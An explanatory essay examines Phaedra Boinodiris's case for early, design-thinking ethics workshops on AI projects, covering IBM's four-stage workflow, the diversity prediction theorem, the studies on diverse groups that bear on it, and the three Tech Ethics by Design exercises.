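# Phaedra Boinodiris on design thinking workshops for ethical AI

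## Who Boinodiris is and why she wants ethics at the start of a project

Phaedra Boinodiris leads the responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting. She argues that a team planning an AI system should work out whom it could harm, and how, before anyone writes code. She prefers to do this in a design thinking workshop, where a mixed group studies what a product's users think, feel and do, and then proposes and revises ideas together.

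Her career began in video games. She co-founded the site WomenGamers.com and joined IBM as its first global lead for "serious games", meaning games with a purpose besides entertainment. The Kenan Institute's profile *Phaedra Boinodiris* credits her with a book on them, *Serious Games for Business*. She later worked with IBM's leadership to set up the responsible AI consulting services she now runs. In 2023 she and Beth Rudden, a former IBM distinguished engineer, published *AI for the Rest of Us*, in which they urge people outside the technology industry to take part in making AI. In 2025 North Carolina Governor Josh Stein appointed her to his AI Leadership Council. He had created it that September to advise him and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training, according to the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council*.

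### Design thinking as she explains it

Boinodiris gave her fullest short account of the method to the Yale psychologist Laurie Santos on the podcast Smart Talks with IBM in June 2022. She described design thinking as a way of working with groups of people to create a shared vision for a product, service or outcome. It typically starts with an empathy map. The group picks an end user, asks what that person is thinking, seeing, hearing and feeling, and then designs something specifically for that person.

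Her example was an IBM exercise about the Titanic. The participants imagined an AI model that predicts how likely a passenger is to get a place in a life raft. Data scientists produced the predictions and ran software that explains how a model reaches its output. Working separately, social scientists and designers asked what a passenger would need to act on the prediction. One passenger might decide not to board, or want a second opinion. Another might contest the result because they had upgraded to first class the day before. In that case, the model could be accurate on the records it had and still be wrong about the passenger, who could correct the error only if a designer had provided a way to object.

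IBM paid for *Building Trustworthy AI*, an episode of Smart Talks with IBM. The episode's page labels it "a paid advertisement from IBM", and the presenter, Malcolm Gladwell, reads a similar notice at the end. The episode is good evidence of what Boinodiris believes, but it does very little to show that the method works.

### The argument for starting early

In Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Trustworthy AI and Ethics with IBM Consulting's Phaedra Boinodiris* (2024), Boinodiris told the interviewer Kate Bevan that she took up AI ethics after reading news stories about organisations that had hurt individuals or society despite the best of intentions. She also described talking to Girl Scouts about image generators. One girl said that a generator had redrawn her brothers and father as cowboys, presidents and astronauts, but her, her sisters and her mother in various states of undress. Another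 girl had asked for a painting of two children in her mountain village in Nepal, and got two blond, blue-eyed children. Boinodiris used both cases to start a conversation about training data, the examples a model learns from.

Bevan closed by asking whether AI would kill everyone. Boinodiris called that a "red herring" and said the danger lay in "our own fallibility". She has in mind harms like the Girl Scouts' and inaccurate or unfair decisions that affect someone's livelihood, and her workshops address harms of this kind.

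Boinodiris then moves from unintended harm to trust. People have reason to trust an AI system only if they can get decent answers about what it is for, how accurate and fair it is, what data about them it uses, whether it can explain a decision that affects them, and whether someone could trick it into disadvantaging them. She calls this a sociotechnical problem, one that depends on people and institutions as well as technology, and says no tool can solve it alone. Fairness is an example because, as she pointed out to Bevan, people hold different views of it, among them equality, equity and meritocracy. An engineer can build a hiring model that selects the same share of applicants from every group, or one that ranks everybody on a single score, but engineering cannot settle which of these the employer ought to want.

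Boinodiris argues that teams make ethical choices early in a project. In *AI ethics and governance in 2025*, Boinodiris (2024) listed questions a team should ask from the beginning: whether the AI solves the problem it is meant to solve, whether experts in the field think the data are the right data, and what unintended effects the system may have and how to reduce them. She wants people from many fields to answer these questions. In early 2025, on the podcast Pondering AI, she added the question of whether AI is appropriate for the task at all, and said that choosing data makes up well over 70% of the effort of developing a model. She gave no source for that number, but her point holds without it, because a team that has chosen a system's purpose and data has already determined much of how the system will affect people.

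In one of her client stories, a company asked IBM to help it expand a model that inferred employees' skills so that it would also judge "soft" skills, such as what kind of communicator a person is. If the company built the expanded model before testing it, the testers could check whether it rated men and women alike. But they would be poorly placed to question whether an employer should score how its staff communicate at all, because the company would already have paid to build it.

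She therefore concludes that ethics cannot work as quality assurance at the end of a project. On Smart Talks with IBM, she mocked that attitude as "I passed the audit, I'm good to go". Gladwell put it more harshly in his commentary on the same episode, saying that a company that leaves these questions to the end has "already failed".

She and Sheri Feinzig, a partner at IBM Consulting, based practical advice on this argument in 2022, in Cognitive World's *10 Lessons Learned for Assessing and Mitigating Unexpected Patterns in AI Models*. Their first lesson is to adopt frameworks for "systemic empathy", Boinodiris's term for a step-by-step effort to consider people whom a project team would normally overlook. They use design thinking sessions for this, and wrote that such a session may lead an organisation to redesign the project, or to halt it because the task is a poor use of AI. That can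 happen only if someone with the power to stop the project is listening.

Boinodiris also makes a commercial case, which is weaker. In 2022 she cited IBM research showing that about 80% of investments in AI get stuck, often at the pilot stage, and said the usual reason was that people did not trust the results. In early 2025 she said 85% of AI projects fail, and blamed a poor link to business strategy and a shortage of skills as well as distrust. In IBM's *Agentic AI and what we should understand*, the figure is 75%. Whichever percentage is right, it measures stalled or failed projects rather than harm to people, and it doesn't show whether an early ethics session would have rescued any of them.

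### Audits

Boinodiris has for years recommended audits, meaning checks of a built AI system against stated criteria, such as a test for gender bias. Her remark about passing the audit, read alone, could easily suggest that she thinks little of them. She and Feinzig open their 2022 article by congratulating readers who have bought or built a model and now want to audit it for bias, and the whole article, including the advice about systemic empathy, is for those readers. They later describe governance as three activities that never end: agreeing on a framework for assessing risk, making an inventory of models and data, and assessing the risk with that framework.

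Her later statements go further. In April 2024 she told Bevan that ordinary users of AI should make a habit of asking when a model was last audited, how often it is audited, and for what. In December 2024 she hoped that the European Union would show the world how to certify third-party auditors, who could then hold organisations accountable for "rogue models". In March 2025, in *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later*, Rudden and Boinodiris called for teams with the budget and authority to audit the AI systems an organisation builds or buys. They also wanted vendor contracts to include clauses for spot-check audits. They did not consider legal compliance enough, because an AI system can be, in their phrase, "lawful but awful".

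Boinodiris thinks an audit alone comes too late. The workshop and the audit complement each other, because how useful an audit is depends on what the auditors look for.

Feinzig and Boinodiris point out that the people a model harms may not belong to any legally protected class. They may be employees with short tenure, for example. An auditor with a standard checklist would test for sex, race and age and pass the model. The auditor would test for tenure only if someone had already thought of the new hires, and the early session is meant to identify such groups.

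### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that earlier is better has a well-known difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. He argued that they can seldom do both at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

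Even careful developers can't foresee all of a technology's effects at the start. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their routines around it. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a similar problem for ethics, which comes either too soon, when it is too speculative to rely on, or too late to shape anything.

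Before anyone builds the skills model, the company needs only a few meetings to drop the idea or choose other data, but the people in those meetings are guessing at how managers will use the scores. Two years after launch, they might know that managers pass over quiet employees for promotion. By then the promotion rules refer to the scores, and many managers have forgotten how they used to decide.

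This supports Boinodiris if she means that some decisions are easy to change only at the start. It would count against a claim that a good enough workshop makes later checks unnecessary, but she doesn't make that claim. The early session is the time to argue about purpose and data, because an organisation that skips it will learn about its worst choices when they are hardest to undo. The audit is still needed to find problems that nobody predicted.

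Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He favoured corrigibility, a common response that means keeping a technology easy to correct after its release. Genus and Stirling revisited his work with responsible innovation in mind in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, which *Ethics Readiness of Technology* cites among its sources for this response. Feinzig and Boinodiris's 2022 article contains a practical version of corrigibility, though it does not use the word. They want lawyers involved in the decision to adopt AI, and they want opt-outs and alternative paths that supplement the AI's scores. A company that has kept another way of judging promotions can switch the model off when an audit goes badly, where it might otherwise explain the audit away.

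Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, and the effects of a single project are usually easier to predict, since a team building yet another hiring model can look up what earlier ones did. The early session should therefore work better on familiar kinds of system than on new ones. Timing is also only part of the problem. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) observes that the dilemma identifies a problem of timing without explaining how the ignorance comes about. Someone in the room may hold the crucial technical knowledge and not recognise it as an ethical matter, or may raise it and find that colleagues in other professions do not take it seriously. On this account, getting the right people together early is necessary but not sufficient.

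### AI agents

Boinodiris's recent statements concern AI agents, systems that take actions and use tools with some independence. In IBM's interview she described agentic AI as roughly several models linked together, each using the previous one's output as its input. She said agents bring new risks and amplify old ones, and that organisations will find it harder to adopt them without basic governance in place. As before, she wants organisations to do the groundwork before they move fast. They should "do the right AI", by choosing uses that fit their mission, and "do AI right", by putting in the effort to earn trust.

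She now also demands that agents be observable, so that people can track what they do. On Pondering AI, she explained that agents leave fewer humans in the loop and fewer chances for oversight. Collingridge's dilemma suggests another reason. When one model feeds the next, a workshop group will struggle to foresee how the combined system will behave, so checks made while it runs matter more. But engineers have to build in the means of watching an agent, so it makes sense to ask for this before they start.

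The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* recommends minimum standards that state agencies must meet before they deploy an AI system and for as long as it operates, with continuing monitoring and recurring security tests. The council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Boinodiris voted for the roadmap on 9 June 2026, when the council adopted it by 16 votes to 1. The roadmap is a collective document, so her vote shows what she was willing to support but not what she would have written herself.

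## Preparing a workshop by settling the purpose, the data and the people

A team that accepts Boinodiris's case for starting early still has to decide what to discuss and whom to ask. IBM divides the discussion into four stages: intent, data sources, evaluation and rollout. In *Cultivating Inclusive, Consent-Driven AI Ethics*, a seven-minute IBM video, a presenter explains that the company uses design thinking to take both executives and technologists through these stages. The transcript does not name the presenter, who shares some phrases with Boinodiris, the named presenter of another IBM video on what AI ethics is. That doesn't prove they are the same person, so it is safer to credit the workflow to IBM.

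### The four stages

At the intent stage, the team states why the organisation is paying for the model and how the model serves its strategy. In Boinodiris's client story, a company wanted a model to judge its employees' communication skills. "To use AI in personnel decisions" would be too vague a purpose to hold the company to. "To find people who would benefit from training as team leaders" is specific enough, and the group can compare later uses with it. A manager who used the scores to decide whom to lay off would have gone beyond that purpose. But the presenter asks only about business strategy, and a harmful project can fit a strategy well, so the group has to ask separately whether a model should do this job at all.

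Next, the team lists the available data and finds out how it was collected. The presenter cares most about consent at this step, and claims that AI gives much better outcomes with data that people have agreed to share. The video gives no evidence for this. There are good reasons to ask for consent, but it doesn't obviously make a model more accurate. If employees who distrust the project refuse to share their messages, the model will learn about communication only from the employees who agree to share theirs.

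IBM describes another difficulty with data in its account of Enterprise Design Thinking for Data and AI, a version of its design method for such projects. Even when a model should not use a person's sex to produce a score, testers may need that information to check whether the scores are fair, which they can't do if the team has deleted it as a precaution.

In the evaluation stage, the group examines the data sources and the likely effects of the proposed model. The ethics exercises, which IBM calls Tech Ethics by Design, belong in this stage. The presenter says that IBM includes them "on an as-needed basis", which leaves open who decides that a project needs them. The exercises are meant to find harms that nobody expected, so expecting no harm is not a good reason to skip them. It would be safer to run them whenever the model's output could affect someone's job, money, health or freedom,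 and to let a team skip them for something like a model that predicts when a printer will run out of toner.

IBM's planning exercises suggest other questions for this stage. Which groups must the system treat equitably, and how will the team identify them? Who will read the model's explanations, and what would make an explanation adequate for that reader?

The presenter says least about the last stage, planning the rollout. IBM's planning exercises again supply some of the missing detail. The team should settle who has to approve the system and what records to keep about its data and algorithms. The team also needs a way to notice drift, a change over time in the data or what they imply. In the skills model, drift could begin as soon as employees learn that the company scores their messages and start writing with the model in mind.

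### The claim that 80% of projects stall

The presenter supports the workflow with the statistic that about 80% of AI efforts get stuck at proof of concept, the trial in which a team tests whether an idea works. Boinodiris cited the same figure on Smart Talks with IBM, where she attributed it only to research "we've done". *Five Pillars of Trustworthy AI*, another IBM video with an unnamed presenter, gives the figure as "over 80%".

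None of these speakers names a study, a year or a sample, and no published source for the number has turned up. They also differ slightly on what they are counting. Boinodiris spoke of investments in AI, the presenter of the workflow video of efforts, and the presenter of the other video of proofs of concept that stall in testing.

Even a well-sourced figure would not clearly support the argument. Organisations run proofs of concept partly to drop ideas that don't work, so a high rate of stalled projects might partly reflect decisions Boinodiris wants teams to make. Anyone preparing a workshop can leave the figure out of the invitation.

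### What IBM's written guidance adds

The four stages set out what a team should discuss and in what order, but they include few questions. IBM's designers had collected many in a separate guide, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Its credits list Adam Cutler and Milena Pribić of IBM Design for AI, Francesca Rossi, who is IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and the designers Noah Treviño and Almas Ahmed, but not Boinodiris.

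The guide has five practices, each with recommended actions and questions for the team. An earlier set of headings is still online in IBM's *Everyday ethics for AI*. The table matches the practices to those headings and gives one paraphrased question for each practice.

| Practice in the 2022 edition | Earlier heading | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Consider outcomes | Accountability | Will the AI decide alone, or will it inform a person who decides? |
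| Align with norms and values | Value alignment | Whose values does the system express, and why theirs? |
| Minimize bias and improve inclusivity | Fairness | How will we find biases that we did not intend? |
| Ensure explainability | Explainability | Which parts of the decision can we explain so that users easily follow? |
| Protect user data | User data rights | How little data can we collect and still serve users well? |

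The earlier headings are nouns, which IBM introduced with a promise to discuss virtues that AI systems should possess. The 2022 headings are instructions to people. The content overlaps heavily, but the later wording suits a workshop better because a developer can more easily treat "fairness" as someone else's responsibility than an instruction to look for biases with the team.

IBM follows one imaginary project through the guide. A hotel chain wants a voice assistant in its rooms that will control the room's facilities, speak the guest's language and pass requests to the service staff. To consider outcomes, design researchers interview guests face to face, and the team lets guests turn the assistant off at any time. When the team considers norms and values, it has to address the device's constant listening for its wake word, the word that activates it. The team has the system delete that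 audio every five seconds, and tells guests that the assistant won't monitor them or keep data without their knowledge. It also consults linguists, because the chain operates in many countries. On user data, guests say in the interviews that they want a summary of what the assistant has learned about them, and at checkout they can tell the hotel to delete it.

The team does less well on bias. It builds a version of the assistant with guest data inherited from the hotel, discovers that the assistant is biased, and starts over with a larger and more varied data set. Many real projects probably go this way, but the data stage of the workflow should prevent this kind of rework. The team also talks to guests, linguists and managers, but never to the staff who will receive the assistant's requests. A housekeeper might have asked how staff would handle many requests at once.

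The guide is part of a wider body of work by IBM's designers. The Design for AI website, in IBM's *Our Practice*, offers designers and developers shared ethics, guidelines and resources. The guide recommends a training course called Team Essentials for AI. A distinguished designer at the company introduced the course in IBM's *Intent* as nine lessons, with a fictional case study and activities that a team can use immediately.

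The designer's group, which had spent three years on the approach, found early on that most IBM teams had one or two AI experts, while the other members often knew too little about AI to be creative about using it. A workshop organiser should expect the same problem when the topic is harms. People who don't know what a model can do need a short introduction before anyone asks them what harm it might cause.

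None of this is evidence that the guide improves products. The OECD's catalogue entry, *IBM Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, contains no reports from people who have used the guide, although it has a space for them.

### Whom to invite

Boinodiris would invite many kinds of people. In December 2024 she asked for experts in linguistics and philosophy, parents, young people, and "everyday people" from different social and economic backgrounds, as well as domain experts who can judge the data. She also wants lawyers involved. On Smart Talks with IBM, she said that an industrial psychologist and an anthropologist were among the most valuable team members on one client project. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2023) reported that she wants the same variety among the people who write an organisation's rules for AI.

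She said in the 2024 interview that such teams build more accurate models, and added, "It's not about morality; it's about math." The mathematics she means appears in an IBM article, which relies on the diversity prediction theorem and a 2004 study by Lu Hong and Scott Page. GovTech's *The Importance of Diversity in AI Isn't Opinion, it's Math*, a sponsored short version of the article, credits the original to her.

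The theorem is Page's name for a fact about averages, as *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* explains. Suppose several people estimate a number, and the group's estimate is the average of their guesses. Then:

group squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared difference between each guess and the group's average. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging it over the group gives the equation, because differences from an average add up to zero and so the cross term vanishes.

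Here are three groups of three people who are guessing a quantity whose true value is 10:

| Guesses | Group average | Group squared error | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 13 | 9 | 1 | 9.67 | 8.67 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 9 | 9.67 | 0.67 |
| 6, 8, 22 | 12 | 4 | 54.67 | 50.67 |

The members of the first two groups are equally accurate on average, but the first group does far better because one member guesses too high and offsets much of the others' error. In the second group everyone guesses too low, so averaging helps very little. Boinodiris's claim is therefore partly true, since if two groups have equally accurate members, the one with more varied guesses has the smaller error.

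The IBM article leaves out the condition about equal accuracy and states only that a crowd's error is small when its diversity is large. The third group shows why the condition matters. Its guesses vary far more than the first group's, and its error is four times as large. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) explains more generally that changing the guesses usually changes both terms on the right of the equation, so more variety can increase the group's error. In Romaniega's example, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Romaniega also quotes Page himself advising against choosing the most diverse group available.

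The article also misstates the theorem as "the wider your variance, the more standard your mean", and the presenter of the workflow video uses nearly the same words. If anything, a wider spread of independent guesses makes their average less certain.

Hong and Page's 2004 study concerns solving problems rather than guessing numbers. In their model, people take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. Hong and Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers. Romaniega sets out these assumptions: no member ever makes a solution worse, some member can improve any solution that isn't the best one, and everyone agrees on which solutions are better. An ethics workshop can't meet the last condition, because Boinodiris invites people with different ideas of fairness, who will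 disagree about what counts as an improvement.

The prediction theorem does not settle her claim either. It applies to averaged estimates of a number that has a true value, whereas a workshop group produces a list of possible harms. If one participant thinks of employees with short tenure, they go on the list even if everyone else forgot them. This could be a better argument for a mixed group than the theorem, since one person with unusual knowledge may be enough, but it depends on what the participants know.

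Boinodiris makes a similar argument later in the same article. Many organisations ask the person responsible for a model to fill in a form about its risks. She observes that most of these people don't know how to evaluate the risks, and may ask how a model could be unfair if it collects no information that identifies anyone. Someone who had been treated badly because of such a model might be able to tell them. She therefore wants people with widely different experiences to discuss a model's effects in a group where they feel safe enough to have difficult conversations.

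### Experiments on diverse groups

Demographic variety does not guarantee varied guesses. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) summarises research by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett, who gave people nine judgment tasks, such as predicting football scores and votes for presidential candidates. They then averaged the answers within demographically similar and mixed groups of eight. The mixed groups were sometimes more accurate, but usually only slightly. The paper, *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, reports that a small mixed group can outperform a homogeneous one only if social identity predicts people's judgments and has at least a moderate effect on them.

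An experiment on programmers is closer to Boinodiris's subject. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model to predict people's mathematics scores from the sort of biographical details found in a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received skewed training data, in which the sample did not represent the population, and the second received data without this problem. The third received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. Each engineer then applied their finished model to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in all. To detect discrimination,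 the researchers included pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

The biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code, and engineers who did well on a test of implicit bias wrote code that was no less biased. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and they built worse models than engineers who had only the reminder.

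One result does support Boinodiris and illustrates Page's theorem with real models. Averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's, because two men's prediction errors were more likely to be similar.

The experiment is a limited test of workshops because the engineers worked on their own models and nobody asked them to discuss who might be harmed. Only about 5% of them were Black or Latino, too few to reveal much about those groups. Still, the experiment gives a team good reason to spend time on its data, and it suggests that hiring a more varied set of programmers will not remove bias on its own.

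A more recent study, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), examined judgments of harm, which are closer to what a workshop group produces. Raters from different demographic groups scored how harmful they found AI-generated images. Scores differed significantly between ethnic groups but very little by age. Even for the two generations that differed most, the chance that a Gen Z rater gave a higher score than a Gen X rater was 0.503, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The groups also differed less when they rated harm to others than when they rated harm to themselves. That is a reason to invite the people a system will affect rather than rely on colleagues to imagine how those people would feel.

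Variety can also help in ways other than widening the range of guesses. *Hidden figures* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people traded fictional assets online, in groups they knew to be ethnically mixed or uniform. In the mixed groups, prices fitted the assets' true values 58% better, and traders were less willing to accept inflated offers. *Hidden figures* takes this as support for the idea that awareness of diversity can improve how a group deliberates. If the same happens in a workshop, participants might question one another's assumptions more. However, the traded assets had true values to compare prices against, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a list of harms.

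Differences in how people think may matter more directly. In three experiments, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that groups were more accurate when they combined intuitive and analytical judgments. In one experiment, this held even though the intuitive judgments were individually less accurate. This finding fits Boinodiris's wish to include anthropologists and designers alongside data scientists better than it fits counting participants by age or sex.

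The people a system will judge also have a claim to be heard about it, whether or not they notice a harm that the engineers missed. Boinodiris accepts this too, since she called inclusion "the ethical path" in the same 2024 interview. That claim is a sounder reason to invite affected people than the mathematical argument about accuracy.

For the skills model, an organiser might begin by inviting a recent hire and an employee who works in a second language, because the model could easily misjudge both. A manager who would use the scores can explain what they would actually be used for. An employment lawyer can say whether the company is allowed to score people this way, and a psychologist who studies communication can say whether the scores would mean anything.

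## Running the three exercises, from listing effects to designing protections

Once a group has a written purpose, a list of the data and the right people in the room, it can start looking for harms. IBM's Tech Ethics by Design does this in three exercises, each building on the one before. In layers of effect, the group lists what the product will do, including things nobody wants it to do. In dichotomy mapping, it picks out the harmful effects. In ethical hacking, it designs a protection against each harm. The last name is misleading, because "ethical hacking" usually means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

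*Cultivating Inclusive, Consent-Driven AI Ethics* covers all three exercises in a few minutes, which is not enough detail to run a session. The designer Kat Zhou published fuller instructions for the first two, and a facilitator will need both sources.

### Layers of effect

The group starts from a description of the proposed product and draws three layers of effects on a whiteboard. Primary effects, which the makers would mention first, go in the middle. In *Designing Ethically Pt.2*, Zhou says the primary effect of the review site Yelp is to let people review and learn about establishments. Secondary effects go around the primary ones. The makers also know about and intend these effects, but the effects matter more to the company than to its users. Twitter's advertising revenue is an example. Tertiary effects go in the outer layer and are those the makers did not intend, whether good or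 bad. Zhou's examples are bullying on Twitter and the part Facebook's algorithm played in spreading fake news. She draws this layer with a blurred edge because a product can have any number of tertiary effects.

The group should spend most of its time on the outer layer, where Zhou's rule is that "quantity matters more than quality". The group can discard far-fetched notes later, but a harm that nobody writes down never reaches the next exercise. By the end, the group should have a wall of notes about tertiary effects.

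Zhou defines tertiary effects as unintended or unforeseen. IBM's presenter calls them "unintended and possibly known", which works better for a workshop because it includes harms that developers knowingly tolerate. If a team knows that its hiring model misreads foreign diplomas, that belongs on the list too. Zhou would probably agree, since she attacks companies in her article for calling such consequences unforeseen.

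A group can easily spoil this exercise by writing down topics such as "bias" or "privacy", which are too broad to design protections against. A useful note describes something that happens to a specific person, such as "The model doesn't recognise a nurse's diploma from Manila, so the recruiter never sees her application."

Groups also run out of ideas, and IBM's presenter offers no technique for finding more, but Zhou offers several. In her motivation matrix, the group pairs each kind of user with each of six motives (incentive, achievement, social acceptance, fear, power and growth) and predicts what that user might do. With the model that scores employees' communication, for example, a quiet employee motivated by fear might send pointless messages to look talkative. In her 360 review, the group maps everyone the product affects, including people who are neither users nor shareholders,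 and draws red lines between those whose relations are strained.

A third technique reverses a formula from BJ Fogg, who studies how design shapes behaviour. Fogg holds that people do something when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Designers normally use the formula to produce a behaviour they want. Zhou has the group take a feature as the prompt, guess what unwanted behaviours could follow, and rank them by likelihood or severity. The ranking is useful because a group with eighty notes won't have time to design a protection for each one.

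### Dichotomy mapping

In IBM's version, the group sorts the tertiary effects into potentially beneficial and potentially harmful ones, then uses the harmful ones in the last exercise. Keeping the beneficial list is useful too, because a clumsy protection might destroy one of those benefits.

Zhou begins with the product's features instead. For each feature, the group lists the good points and then imagines the feature taken to an extreme. Facebook ranked its news feed by engagement to show people the most relevant posts from friends and family, and ended up favouring clickbait. The group then separates effects on individuals, which Zhou calls micro, from effects on society, which she calls macro. A user's increased anxiety after reading the feed is a micro effect, and more polarised politics is a macro effect. Zhou's slides for a conference workshop, *Ethical design is not a spectator sport*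 (2022), apply the same split to Airbnb, where a traveller gets a cheap, comfortable room but the neighbourhood may gentrify.

IBM has also taught a version close to Zhou's. In *Enterprise AI Ethics*, another IBM video, the presenter imagines a hotel system that chooses guests' rooms and might put someone who is going skydiving on a higher floor. The presenter lists the benefits of such features, then asks whether anyone is selling the data to advertisers, whether the data are secure, and whether disabled guests can use the interface.

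Starting from features makes it harder to overlook part of the product. But some harms come from misusing the whole system, as when a manager uses communication scores to choose whom to lay off, and a group that works only through the feature list could miss them. A group with enough time should sort its notes as IBM suggests and then go through the features as Zhou does.

An effect that helps one person and hurts another doesn't fit neatly into either of the two columns. For example, a hiring model that favours applicants who live nearby is good for them but bad for anyone who would have moved for the job. Participants tend to argue about which column is right, but they could put the note in both and write beside it who gains and who loses.

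### Ethical hacking

The group brings its list of harms to this exercise, along with the organisation's principles for AI. It asks what rights those principles give the people concerned. Then, for each harm, it asks how the design could protect those rights. At the end, the group should have a list of protections, each attached to a particular harm.

Turning principles into rights is useful because a principle like fairness is too general to design from. A right belongs to somebody, and a tester can check whether a product respects it. But people can derive different rights from the same principle. One participant may think fairness entitles a job applicant to keep an old conviction private, and another may think it entitles the employer to know. IBM's presenter gives no way to settle this, so the facilitator should write down both positions and find out who will decide between them.

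The presenter also treats "the individual" and "the end user" as the same person when discussing rights, but in workplace systems they are often different people. The manager who reads the communication scores is the end user, but the employee needs the protection. The group should therefore work out rights for everyone named in its notes.

A common mistake is to accept a promise as a protection. In *Enterprise AI Ethics*, the presenter proposes a "guardrail" for the hotel, meaning a rule that the AI system has to follow. The example is that the hotel does not sell data to advertisers. But the hotel's managers would make that sale, and they can change their minds. If the system deleted each guest's data at checkout, the hotel would have much less to sell.

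Another weakness of the exercise is that a group asking only how to protect people from a harm has already assumed that it can protect them. No step in the sequence covers harms that have no good protection. This matters for Boinodiris's argument because she and Feinzig wrote that these sessions may lead a client to halt a project. A facilitator should add a step that refers such harms to whoever has the power to stop the project.

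### Where the exercises came from

IBM's presenter does not mention Zhou, who was a product designer at IBM Security and created Design Ethically, the project that includes both of her exercises. According to her biography in WebExpo's *Intro to Design Ethically*, she worked with IBM's AI design team to pilot its methods with the company's product teams. Women Talk Design, which promotes women as conference speakers, also describes the pilot in its summary of her talk about the lessons. *Practitioner Trajectories of Engagement with Ethics-Focused Method Creation* (2022) lists Design Ethically among the toolkits that came from practising designers rather than academic research.

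The origin of ethical hacking is less clear. Zhou's article contains no such exercise, and neither does Everyday Ethics, an online catalogue of more than fifty methods, including several of Zhou's. (IBM's guide of similar name is a separate work.) The best clue is a figure in Feinzig and Boinodiris's 2022 article for Cognitive World, which reproduces the sequence with the caption "Tech Ethics by Design from IBM Design Fundamentals". The article links Boinodiris to the exercises, and the caption suggests that IBM's designers assembled them. They may have added ethical hacking themselves, but nobody seems to have published an account of who devised it.

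IBM also left out parts of Zhou's method:

| | Tech Ethics by Design | Design Ethically |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercises | No check within the sequence | Ask whether the problem ought to be addressed |
| Material for dichotomy mapping | Tertiary effects | Features, each pushed to its extreme |
| Scale of effects | No distinction | Individuals or society |
| From harm to protection | Principles, then rights, then a protection | No set procedure |
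| After release | No step within the sequence | A checklist on autonomy, transparency and safety |

Zhou's first check comes after the team has defined a user's need and before it designs anything. The team asks whether meeting that need would hurt somebody else. For example, a service like Airbnb would help hosts and tourists in a new community, but the team would ask whether it could operate there without gentrifying the area. Zhou doesn't want teams to give up every product with a drawback, because then "we'd never develop anything". In her 2022 workshop, she also had participants ask whether there was an alternative that needed no technology. IBM's wider workflow covers some of this in its work on intent and rollout, but a team that runs only the three exercises will miss both the early check and the later one.

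Boinodiris emphasizes who takes part. The catalogue's instructions, in Everyday Ethics' *Layers of Effect* and *Dichotomy Mapping*, name only the design team as participants. The wider group she would invite is more likely to know what belongs in the outer layer of effects.

### The credentials project

Tyszko and Boinodiris (2023) describe a client project that seems to have used this method. The client was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, where Jason Tyszko is a senior vice president. It wanted to know whether AI could turn a person's past experience into digital credentials that the person could check and then share with employers.

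The Foundation and the nonprofit Education Design Lab launched the project, Experience You, in December 2022, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library. The AI had to gather evidence of learning and work from PDFs, audio and video files, test results and digital badges, and convert it into a standard format. The first call for participants drew nearly 50 responses, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Experience You*. More than 20 teams signed up, and eight finished with prototypes.

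The Foundation asked IBM's Open Innovation Community to help it assess the risks. Building on the project's existing use cases, the participants chose four personas (invented but specific users whom a team keeps in mind while designing): a caregiver, a ride-share driver, a soldier and an incarcerated person. IBM Design adapted its design thinking sessions so that the teams could identify unintended outcomes that might follow when such people used the AI. The participants determined the personas' rights using the Foundation's four principles of safety, accountability, fairness and efficacy. Ethical hacking follows the same order, although Tyszko and Boinodiris do not name any of the three exercises.

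The eight teams, who were outside developers and not IBM staff, presented their results on 18 July 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Mid-Year Meeting & Experience You Demonstrations* (2023) lists the testing organisation ETS, the companies Eduworks and AstrumU, and Case Western Reserve University on the agenda.

Tyszko and Boinodiris give broad topics as examples of what might go wrong, namely bias, data privacy and accessibility for people with limited language or computer skills. They don't report any specific harm that a team found or any change that a team made to its prototype. They write that the teams showed they had "thoughtfully considered" how to mitigate risks, which a team could do without changing anything. They don't say when the sessions took place during the six months the teams had to build their prototypes. If the sessions came near the end, this was not a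 case of considering ethics before writing code.

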